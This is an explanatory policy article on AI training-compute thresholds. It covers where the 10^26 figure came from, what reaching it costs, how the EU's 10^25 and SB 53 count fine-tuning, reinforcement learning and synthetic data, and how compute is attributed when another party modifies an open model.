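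The appendix does not derive the number. Its authors thought that no broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous abilities, and they knew of no rigorous way to predict which planned model would. A figure somewhat above the largest existing models was a sensible place to start looking, but the paper has no evidence that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at 3 × 10^25 or 10^27. Nor did every listed author necessarily endorse the idea. One of them, Sara Hooker of Cohere, wrote in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

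No public document shows how the number reached the order, or that it came from this paper. The best-known account of the drafting concerns RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Its president, Jason Matheny, had urged the Senate Armed Services Committee to support using the Defense Production Act, the law the administration later relied on, to make companies report large training runs. In a hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the thresholds. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, had made to a Senate subcommittee on RAND's behalf six weeks earlier. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as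 initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND may well have shaped the reporting requirement, but this evidence doesn't show who chose 10^26.

### The official reason: catching the next generation

The closest thing to an official explanation is a remark reported in the Time article *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who had attended a briefing on the order, told Henshall that an administration official had said the threshold would spare current models but would probably catch the next generation of the most advanced ones. The remark is second-hand, but it fits the numbers.

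Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Henshall also reports Epoch AI's finding that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a model above 10^26 would have appeared by the middle of 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. As of July 2024, however, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above the threshold. The order ended six months later, so its reporting rule had little time to apply to the models it was meant for.

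The claim that no existing model exceeded the threshold is less certain than it sounds, because Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is one of its roughest estimates. Officials may have had better information from the companies, but they did not publish any.

A factor of five is also a narrow margin. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, improved a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Better techniques could therefore raise a model of GPT-4's size to the level expected of a much larger one. They argue that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no current model is dangerous even with such improvements. They suggest that it could allow a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

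State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, gave a related reason in a 2024 letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to ABC News, he argued that testers had already checked the existing public models for highly hazardous abilities, and that 10^26 was a clear way to exempt models known to be incapable of critical harm. This is a good reason to exempt the models of 2024 but a weaker one to exempt every later model below 10^26, because a developer with better algorithms might use 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model with abilities that no tester had seen in 2024.

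### What 10^26 operations cost

A high threshold can also limit regulation to companies rich enough to comply with it. Anderljung and colleagues argued explicitly that a developer who can afford a very large training run can probably afford safety testing too. They estimated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. SB 1047 later included a $100 million minimum in its definition. That cost was a reason for the executive order's figure is only an inference, because no official is on record giving that reason.

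The cost of renting the chips is:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the chip in the earlier example, with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the same calculation for two Nvidia chips in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). The table shows Clark's results alongside the figure above and adds a hypothetical faster chip.

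| Chip | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Price per hour | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 3.12 × 10^14 | 60% | $0.80 | 148 million | $119 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 40% | $2 | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2 | 35 million | $69 million |
| Imaginary later chip | 4 × 10^15 | 40% | $3 | 17 million | $52 million |

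The A100 result depends on an optimistic utilisation of 60%. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* gives 30% to 40% as the usual range, and at 40% the A100 run would cost about $178 million. Clark also multiplies the H100 result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which raises it from $69 million to $104 million. The same allowance would raise the $139 million figure to about $208 million. "About $100 million" was thus a fair, if slightly low, estimate of the cost of reaching the threshold in 2023 and 2024.

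Actual budgets were probably larger. A legal commentary on JD Supra judged that only a handful of private organisations could train a model large enough to trigger the order's reporting rule. It also noted that OpenAI had indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. At Clark's A100 rates, 2 × 10^25 operations cost only about $24 million, so OpenAI must have paid higher rates, got less computation from its chips, or included expenses other than the final run.

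The cost of reaching 10^26 operations falls as a dollar buys more of them. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, a run that costs $139 million today will cost $69 million in two years, $35 million in four and $17 million in six. The JD Supra commentary expected a faster decline, by a factor of ten every few years. Cheaper chips bring the threshold within reach of smaller developers without changing how dangerous a model trained with 10^26 operations is, so the argument that only rich companies will cross it will eventually stop holding. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* warned when the order came out that 10^26 might not be such a high bar in five or ten years.

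### A round number and its copies

The figure of 10^26 was probably also chosen partly because it is round, although this is an inference from phrases such as "for example" and "(say)" in the 2023 paper. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 would also have been below a threshold of 5 × 10^25, but on the six-month doubling trend developers would have reached that threshold in about 8 months, instead of 14 for 10^26. Still, compute estimates for the largest models were too rough to justify a more precise figure.

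Critics called the number arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a model needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer. The order required only reports, but his objection would be serious if it had imposed a ban. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, told ABC News that the criticism was partly legitimate because thresholds don't capture exactly what their supporters want. He still considered the operation count the best measure available.

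Later legislators mostly took the number from earlier texts. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the first version of SB 1047 closely resembled the order's interim definition. The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York adopted California's language in 2026.

Consistency is useful because a developer can count its operations once and know whether it meets the threshold in every state. But the agreement among American laws is not independent support for 10^26, because they largely repeat one choice. That choice suited the models and chip prices of 2023, which had changed by the time legislators copied it in 2025 and 2026.

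### Why the EU chose 10^25

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, weeks after the American order, and set their threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. They chose a lower figure mostly because the Act aimed to cover models at the level of the most advanced ones, including those already in use. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, was above the European threshold, whereas no existing model would have reached 10^26.

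Heim and Koessler describe choosing a threshold as choosing which range of models to cover. In mid-2024 they put the largest existing models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and expected the next ones to fall between 10^26 and 10^27. The American threshold mainly covered future models, whose abilities were hardest to predict. The European one also covered current models, which some developers had tested and declared free of dangerous abilities. They thought a government might reasonably want to verify those claims and ensure that every developer at that level ran such tests.

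The lower threshold, 10^25 operations, covers far more developers. Reaching it costs about $14 million on the assumptions used above, and Clark estimated about $10 million, including the allowance for failures. Clark guessed that Mistral, a French company much smaller than OpenAI, had already passed the threshold, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate many more companies than it expected.

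### Why biological models had a lower threshold

The administration seems to have published no derivation of the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models either. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI. They suggested that more targeted rules might suit such models, for example one built to make pathogens more virulent. A separate threshold fits that advice, though they did not propose a figure.

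Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures, generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. This could explain a threshold of 10^24, but not why the order's threshold for biological models is ten times lower, at 10^23. Perhaps the drafters wanted an extra margin because biological weapons could do so much harm, but no official is known to have said so.

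The cost argument does not apply to the 10^23 threshold for biological tools. Training with 10^23 operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or $139,000 at $2 an hour, which many university laboratories could afford. Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold made sense for these tools, partly because so many developers could exceed it. They also noted that research on the tools' scaling laws was thin and that the quality of training data mattered much more than it does for general-purpose models. As of July 2024, however, they knew of only one model whose estimated training compute exceeded the threshold.

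### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

Policymakers can use a compute threshold to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, or to cover whichever developers are ahead. In 2023 one number could do both, because a developer who trained a model well beyond GPT-4's size would be ahead of the others and might also be the first to produce a dangerous ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses this reasoning to suggest a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount then expected for GPT-5.

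The two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions as the technology changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If so, a given ability needs half as much compute nine months later, and a threshold tied to that ability has to fall. The same article reports that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a threshold meant to catch only those models has to rise at about that rate.

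The following figures start from 10^26 operations in October 2023. They are based on the assumptions that the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months and that the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year.

| October of | Threshold for a fixed level of ability | Threshold for whoever is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
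| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,000. Both are projections of older trends, not measurements of recent models. Erben and colleagues caution that testing algorithmic efficiency at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The direction of each change is more reliable than its size, because the first threshold falls as long as algorithms improve and the second rises as long as the largest training runs keep growing.

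*Frontier AI Regulation* already contained both aims. Its main definition concerned dangerous abilities, and its appendix suggested that a compute threshold could fall by a formula as algorithms improved, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. But some of its authors preferred to regulate development at the frontier, such as by covering models that used more training compute than any already in use.

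Erben and colleagues firmly prefer a threshold that tracks the most advanced models. They recommend setting it to identify the top 10 to 20 and raising it regularly as training runs grow, which would mean roughly doubling it at each six-month review. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower figure could cover many old models that nobody considers advanced any more. Their approach keeps the regulator's workload manageable. Its weakness is that an ability can remain dangerous after it stops being rare, and Erben and colleagues would leave most such cases to other kinds of regulation.

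Heim and Koessler add reasons for changing the threshold that are unrelated to the pace of training. If tests show that models just above the threshold are harmless, a regulator should raise it. If society gets better at defending itself against misuse, a given capability poses less risk, so the threshold can fall more slowly or rise. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold only if the regulator wants to exempt smaller developers who can now afford large training runs, which means accepting more risk.

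Legislators have not always settled on one aim. The EU AI Act defines its target by reference to the most advanced models, which implies a rising threshold. Yet it also directs the Commission to take account of better algorithms, which alone would call for a lower threshold if the aim is a fixed level of ability. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have covered smaller models as algorithms improved. The final version replaced that clause with the $100 million minimum, which would have narrowed the bill's reach as computing became cheaper.

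The Institute for Law & AI warns that a fixed threshold such as 10^26 may come to include large models that present little risk, exclude smaller ones that deserve attention, or do both.

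## Counting the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A fixed threshold needs a rule for which of a developer's operations count. Cumulative training compute is the sum of the operations in the original training run and in all later training of the same model, including any after release. California and the European Union both use a cumulative total, but neither has fully settled which operations to include, and the unsettled ones can be numerous enough to move a model across the threshold.

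### California's rule

Under California's SB 53, a model's total training compute includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone reached 10^26.

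Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether a developer's own fine-tuning counted toward the 10^26 threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) described how a developer could have exploited this gap to improve on a model just below the threshold. If it trained a new model from scratch with more than 10^26 operations, it would have had to report it. If it instead used a similar amount of extra compute to fine-tune the old model, it might not have had to report anything. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant gain of about 2% in a language model's general performance once it reached 14.4% of the original compute.

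SB 53 has no such minimum. If a developer pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25, about 13% of the original compute, the total under SB 53 is 1.07 × 10^26. Under the 15% rule the fine-tuning would not count, and the total would stay at 9.5 × 10^25. California's version seems better, because small amounts of fine-tuning can matter a good deal for particular abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models for which fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning can have a significant effect on narrow tasks.

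Counting everything means keeping records of many small jobs. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Some stages are negligible. Training Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, on pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. But 20% is a generous allowance for a model near a threshold. A developer that tracked 9 × 10^25 operations and left out just under 20% of the true total could have used 1.12 × 10^26.

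SB 53 doesn't define "material". The word "other" in the phrase "other material modifications" suggests that the legislators regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material in themselves, though a developer could argue that a trivial round of fine-tuning falls outside the rule. That argument would rarely be worth making, since trivial rounds add few operations.

### Cumulative compute in the EU

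Under recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, cumulative compute includes compute used for activities and methods meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The recital's examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly updates the parameters. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

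California's rule counts computation used for a list of activities, while the EU's counts computation that made the model more capable. If a developer spends months generating training data before the first run, that work could count in the EU, but it does not clearly fit any activity on California's list.

The Commission applies the cumulative total to the 10^25 threshold. It uses a narrower total to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, for which the indicative figure is 10^23. For that test, a provider of a model without systemic risk counts only the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct totals under the guidelines.

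### What is in and out of the count

The table compares the two sets of rules with the advice of Erben and colleagues. Entries marked "probably" are interpretations, because the source text doesn't address the item.

| Item | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Probably out | In, with discarded samples | Out if other models could use the data |
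| Generating public synthetic data | Probably out | Out | Out |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Probably in | Probably in | In |
| Exploratory and failed experiments | Probably out | Out | Out |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Probably out | Out | Out |
| Merged models | Unclear | All the merged parts count | Shared base once, plus each part's own training |
| Several products from one base | Probably a separate total for each | Unclear | Not addressed |

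#### Synthetic data made by another model

The Commission counts the forward passes that produced the data, including those for data the developer threw away. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the best 10.

Generating synthetic data can account for most of a small model's total. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. That takes 8 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on the best 1 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^23 operations. The smaller model's total under the European rules is 8.3 × 10^24, nearly all of it from generating the data. The total excludes the operations used to train the larger model, which matters for distillation.

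Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also use. They compare such data with text written by people, whose production nobody counts, and point out that an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a dataset. They also object to treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. These are good practical arguments, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly have left it out altogether.

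The guidelines do exclude publicly accessible data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that made the data itself. Yet on a literal reading, such a developer could remove the operations used to generate the data from its total by publishing the dataset. A developer that buys data needs the number of active parameters in the seller's model to work out the operations, and the seller may keep that number secret.

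#### Failed and exploratory runs

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to test ideas. The guidelines exclude computation that helps only through what people learn from it, such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. They also exclude failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare such experiments to earlier published research, which also improves new models without counting toward their training compute. SB 53 refers to "the original training run", in the singular, which also suggests that these experiments don't count.

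Compute is hard to count when a training run fails partway. A developer normally restarts from the last saved copy of the parameters and loses the work done since. Neither SB 53 nor the guidelines address this lost work. The test that Erben and colleagues propose excludes it because it didn't contribute to the final parameters. A log of chip activity still includes it, so a developer using the hardware method has to subtract it.

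The Commission counts the compute used to generate a sample that the developer rejected in favour of a better one, but not the compute used to generate a sample for an unsuccessful experiment. Developers can sometimes choose how to describe a batch of rejected data, and their choice will affect the total.

#### Evaluation

Testing a model uses forward passes but doesn't change its parameters. The guidelines exclude "purely diagnostic" work, including evaluations and red-teaming, and nothing in SB 53's list covers it. The exclusion is also sensible policy, because counting this compute would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. It presumably ends if the developer trains on the test results. For example, if the developer uses answers from red-teaming to train a model on what to avoid, generating those answers would no longer be purely diagnostic.

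Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because nobody can separate it cleanly from training that improves abilities, and some safety techniques do that too.

#### Merged models

Developers can combine two models by averaging their parameters. The guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined parameters, but don't explicitly cover models that share a base model. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, then add the training unique to each model. If the base model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and two specialised copies each took a further 1.5 × 10^25, the merged model's total would be 9 × 10^25. Counting the base twice would give 1.5 × 10^26.

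The Commission and its advisers disagree about how to count compute for models that a developer assembles from older ones. Suppose a developer initializes a mixture of experts with the parameters of ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would assign the result the largest single total, 10^25, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could hide operations this way by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the existing parameters counts, so the total would be 10^26 if the ten models were trained separately. SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", which fits a single parent model. It is unclear whether the compute of a second parent counts.

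#### Several products from one base

A developer may pretrain one base model and turn it into a general assistant, a coding model and a model for scientists. If the base took 7 × 10^25 operations and each product took another 2 × 10^25, each product's total is 9 × 10^25, and the developer has used 1.3 × 10^26 altogether. SB 53's threshold applies to the computing used to train "a foundation model". The coding model's additional training did not contribute to the assistant, so the natural reading is that the developer has three models below 10^26.

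The guidelines complicate this by treating everything the provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, whether before or after release. Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a base model and another 10^24 to develop each of three products from it. Each product totals 9 × 10^24 if counted separately, which is below the European threshold, but together they total 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds it. The general rule about contributing to capabilities supports separate totals, since one branch contributes nothing to another, while the broad definition of a model supports adding them up, so it would help if the Commission said which applies.

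### The arithmetic of reinforcement learning

The open item with the most operations at stake is probably the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The model first writes its attempts, at about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and then trains on some or all of them, at about 6. So:

reinforcement learning compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on)

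For example, a developer might pretrain a model with 400 billion active parameters on 29 trillion tokens, have it generate 25 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning, and train it on 7.5 trillion of those.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 29 trillion | 6 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 25 trillion | 2 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
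| Training on selected attempts | 7.5 trillion | 6 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| **Total with generation** | | | **1.08 × 10^26** |
| **Total without generation** | | | **8.8 × 10^25** |

The developer's work is the same either way, but the model is above the 10^26-operation threshold if the generated attempts count and below it if they don't.

How much this matters depends on what share of the generated tokens the developer trains on. If the model trains once on every token, generation makes up 25% of the reinforcement learning compute. That rises to 53% if it trains on 30% of them, as here, 77% at 10%, and 97% at 1%. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would have captured about 0.2%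 of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would therefore count the attempts. Their test is whether the computation produces training material that depends on the model's current state, and attempts do, because they show what the model can and can't yet manage. The Commission's guidelines don't mention attempts, but their example of 100 samples describes almost the same process, and their general rule covers attempts. SB 53 includes computing for reinforcement learning, which requires attempts to score. A developer could reply that the statute counts operations used to train a model, and that generating text is the same operation the model later performs for customers. The broader reading is stronger, partly because SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. Still, the question is unsettled, and the answer could determine whether a developer at 8.8 × 10^25 by the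 narrow count crosses the 10^26 threshold.

The test that Erben and colleagues propose is awkward to apply when a developer saves a model's attempts from reinforcement learning, because the worked solutions can make good fine-tuning data for another model. The compute used to generate them clearly counts toward the first model. For the second model, Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute because the data is reusable, while the Commission would include it if the data is private.

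Scoring the attempts adds more operations, and many developers use a separate reward model to do it. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the reward model but don't address the compute used to run it. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run it. Some methods also pass the selected attempts through a frozen copy of the original model, to compare it with the version in training. In the example, this would add 2 operations per parameter for each of 7.5 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^24 operations. The total would rise to 1.14 × 10^26 if generation is counted and 9.4 × 10^25 if it isn't.

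The formula also leaves out some computation, which makes its estimate too low. A model learning to use software reads web pages, files and error messages during its attempts, and each token it reads takes about as much computation as one it writes. Long attempts also require more attention computation than the simple multipliers allow for.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

Until recently, counting a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have made little difference to whether a model crossed a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues made an educated guess that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, around 1% of its pretraining compute. Developers then began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate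 that about 20% of the compute budget went to training after pretraining. They say they would probably not have expected this shift a year earlier. They also note that this training brought disproportionately large improvements, but caution against generalising from one model.

A percentage like this should be reported with the counting rule behind it. In the worked example, reinforcement learning makes up 35% of the total if generation is counted and about 20% if it is not.

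No developer appears to have published how many operations went into each training stage of a leading model released in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute. But company-wide allocation isn't enough to work out the figures for one model, since much of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments and serving customers.

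The best recent evidence concerns total training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread, relays a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This limits the total but doesn't show how much of it was reinforcement learning, which could be a small or large share of a model's 9 × 10^25 operations. The clarification, as relayed, also leaves unclear whether the figure includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which could determine whether a model close to 10^26 crosses the threshold.

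Reinforcement learning is too important to leave out. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. He discusses pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits on AI development and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A threshold on pretraining compute alone would also fail to account for reinforcement learning.

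### Crossing the threshold after release

Cumulative compute never goes down, so a model that its developer keeps training will eventually cross any fixed threshold. For example, a model released at 8.8 × 10^25 operations reaches 10^26 after six months if it receives another 2 × 10^24 every month. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, inferred from published loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue to pretrain existing models, though this is an outsider's guess.

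Under California's SB 53, an updated model becomes a frontier model once its total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. If the developer had no frontier models before, it becomes a frontier developer, probably when it starts an update that it intends to take past the threshold. The law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An update that crosses the threshold doesn't fit either phrase perfectly, because the product may not be new and the previous version was not a frontier model. The sensible reading is that the update counts as a new frontier model and that the report is due by the time the developer deploys it.

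The older version keeps its own compute total, so it remains below the threshold even if some customers continue to use it. The developer need not report a critical safety incident to the state if it involves only that version. An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

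Every later update is also above 10^26, but not every one needs a new report. The counting rule covers "material" modifications, while the reporting rule covers "substantially modified" models, and SB 53 defines neither term. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it decides that a change is substantial enough to need a new report. In effect it sets its own standard, though it can face a penalty for not following it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a standard.

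The European rules require a provider to estimate cumulative compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate falls below 10^25, the provider must keep monitoring actual and expected compute use, including after release, so that it can notify the Commission in time. The notification must give the estimated total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. The systemic-risk duties begin when the model meets the threshold, even if the provider contests the classification.

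The Commission evidently counts training after release, since it requires monitoring throughout the lifecycle. A provider might object that Recital 111 refers to improvements made "prior to deployment", but the Commission can reply that each update happens before the updated version is deployed. Because the Commission regards all the versions as one model, crossing the threshold seems to bring the older versions under the same duties, unlike in California.

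That broad definition also helps some providers. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A model released in July 2025 that crosses 10^25 operations through updates in 2026 would therefore seem to keep the later deadline, while a new model trained with the same compute would not.

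These rules cover training by the original developer. In the EU, they also cover training done on the developer's behalf, so hiring a contractor doesn't restart the count. For further training by an independent company, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a separate threshold of one-third of the original compute. A developer can restart the count by pretraining a new model from random parameters. If it starts from the old model's parameters, the old compute still counts under the guidelines.

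## When someone else fine-tunes the model

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. Such models are called open-weight or open models. An open model that someone else has modified is the work of at least two parties, so a law based on training compute must specify which operations count toward each party's total.

The two obvious ways to count compute when someone else fine-tunes a model both fail. If whoever modifies the model takes on its whole total, a student who spent an afternoon adjusting a model above 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result. If each party counts only the operations it performed, three companies could take turns training one model with 4 × 10^25 operations each, and none would reach the threshold even though the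 finished model would total 1.2 × 10^26.

Two cases help compare the rules legislators have tried. In the first, a firm adds 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model that another company trained with 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the firm's share takes about 14 million hours on the chip from the earlier examples and costs about $28 million. In the second, a hobbyist adds 10^20 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. This takes about 69 chip-hours, costs about $139, and raises the total by one part in two million. If the model has 400 billion active parameters, 10^20 operations are enough to train it on about 42 million tokens, the length of a few hundred books.

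Companies already do the kind of work described in the first case, whatever the scale. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes how the company builds its own models from an open-weight model. The company updates all the weights, while many firms use cheaper methods that adjust only a small part of the model. The report presents this approach as a new way to develop frontier models.

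### A separate threshold for fine-tuning

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which was vetoed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with computing costing more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. Below that level, the bill called the result a "covered model derivative" and kept the original developer responsible for it.

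The original developer's safety protocol had to address the risks of derivatives, and its testing procedure had to assess what modifications after training could do. The bill expressly counted removing safeguards against misuse as such a modification. It also banned releasing a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, the developer's duties to shut models down and report incidents covered only the derivatives it controlled. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a June draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

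The June draft had the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations but no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Legislators later added a $10 million minimum, which would have made little difference at first. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the minimum would have excluded no one above the threshold unless the price fell below 48 cents. The minimum would have mattered more if the state agency in charge had wanted to lower the threshold, because the agency could not change the dollar amounts, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out. At $2 per chip-hour, lowering the threshold below about 7 × 10^24 operations would have had no further effect, because fine-tuning on that scale costs less than $10 million.

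The late addition also seems to have introduced a mistake. In the June draft, every copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The final text added the $10 million test to this definition too, so a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, the hobbyist's $139 version was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The same would have been true of most modified versions of open models, so the ban on releasing dangerous derivatives would not have applied to them. The drafters can hardly have intended this. The original developer would still have had to test for the effects of modifications, since that duty had no minimum cost.

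There is another gap in the first case. The separate threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was not covered. The firm could therefore have added another 9 × 10^25 operations, doubling the total to 1.8 × 10^26, without fine-tuning a covered model. Whether the main threshold covered the result would depend on whether the two companies' operations counted together, which the bill did not address directly. The bill defined a developer as a person who performed the initial training with enough computing power and at sufficient cost, or who fine-tuned above the separate threshold. Neither company fit that description, so probably nobody would have been responsible.

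### The one-third rule in the EU

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier is someone who further trains another developer's model independently of that developer. They become the provider of the modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In the guidelines, it expects few modifications to exceed this threshold today, but more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

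The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 1 trillion additional tokens takes 3 × 10^23 operations for a model with 50 billion active parameters and 3 × 10^24 for one with 500 billion. If a fixed threshold fell between those two figures, only whoever modified the larger model would become a provider, even though both made the same modification.

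With a fraction, though, the compute needed to become a provider rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company could add 3 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 10^27 and stay under one third. The indicative test would not make it a provider, even though it had used three times California's compute threshold for a frontier developer. SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead becomes a smaller share of the original compute as models grow. It is 30% of 10^26 operations, close to the European fraction, but only 3% of 10^27.

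#### When the original figure is unknown

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which is a third of 10^25;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations if it is any other general-purpose model, which is a third of 10^23.

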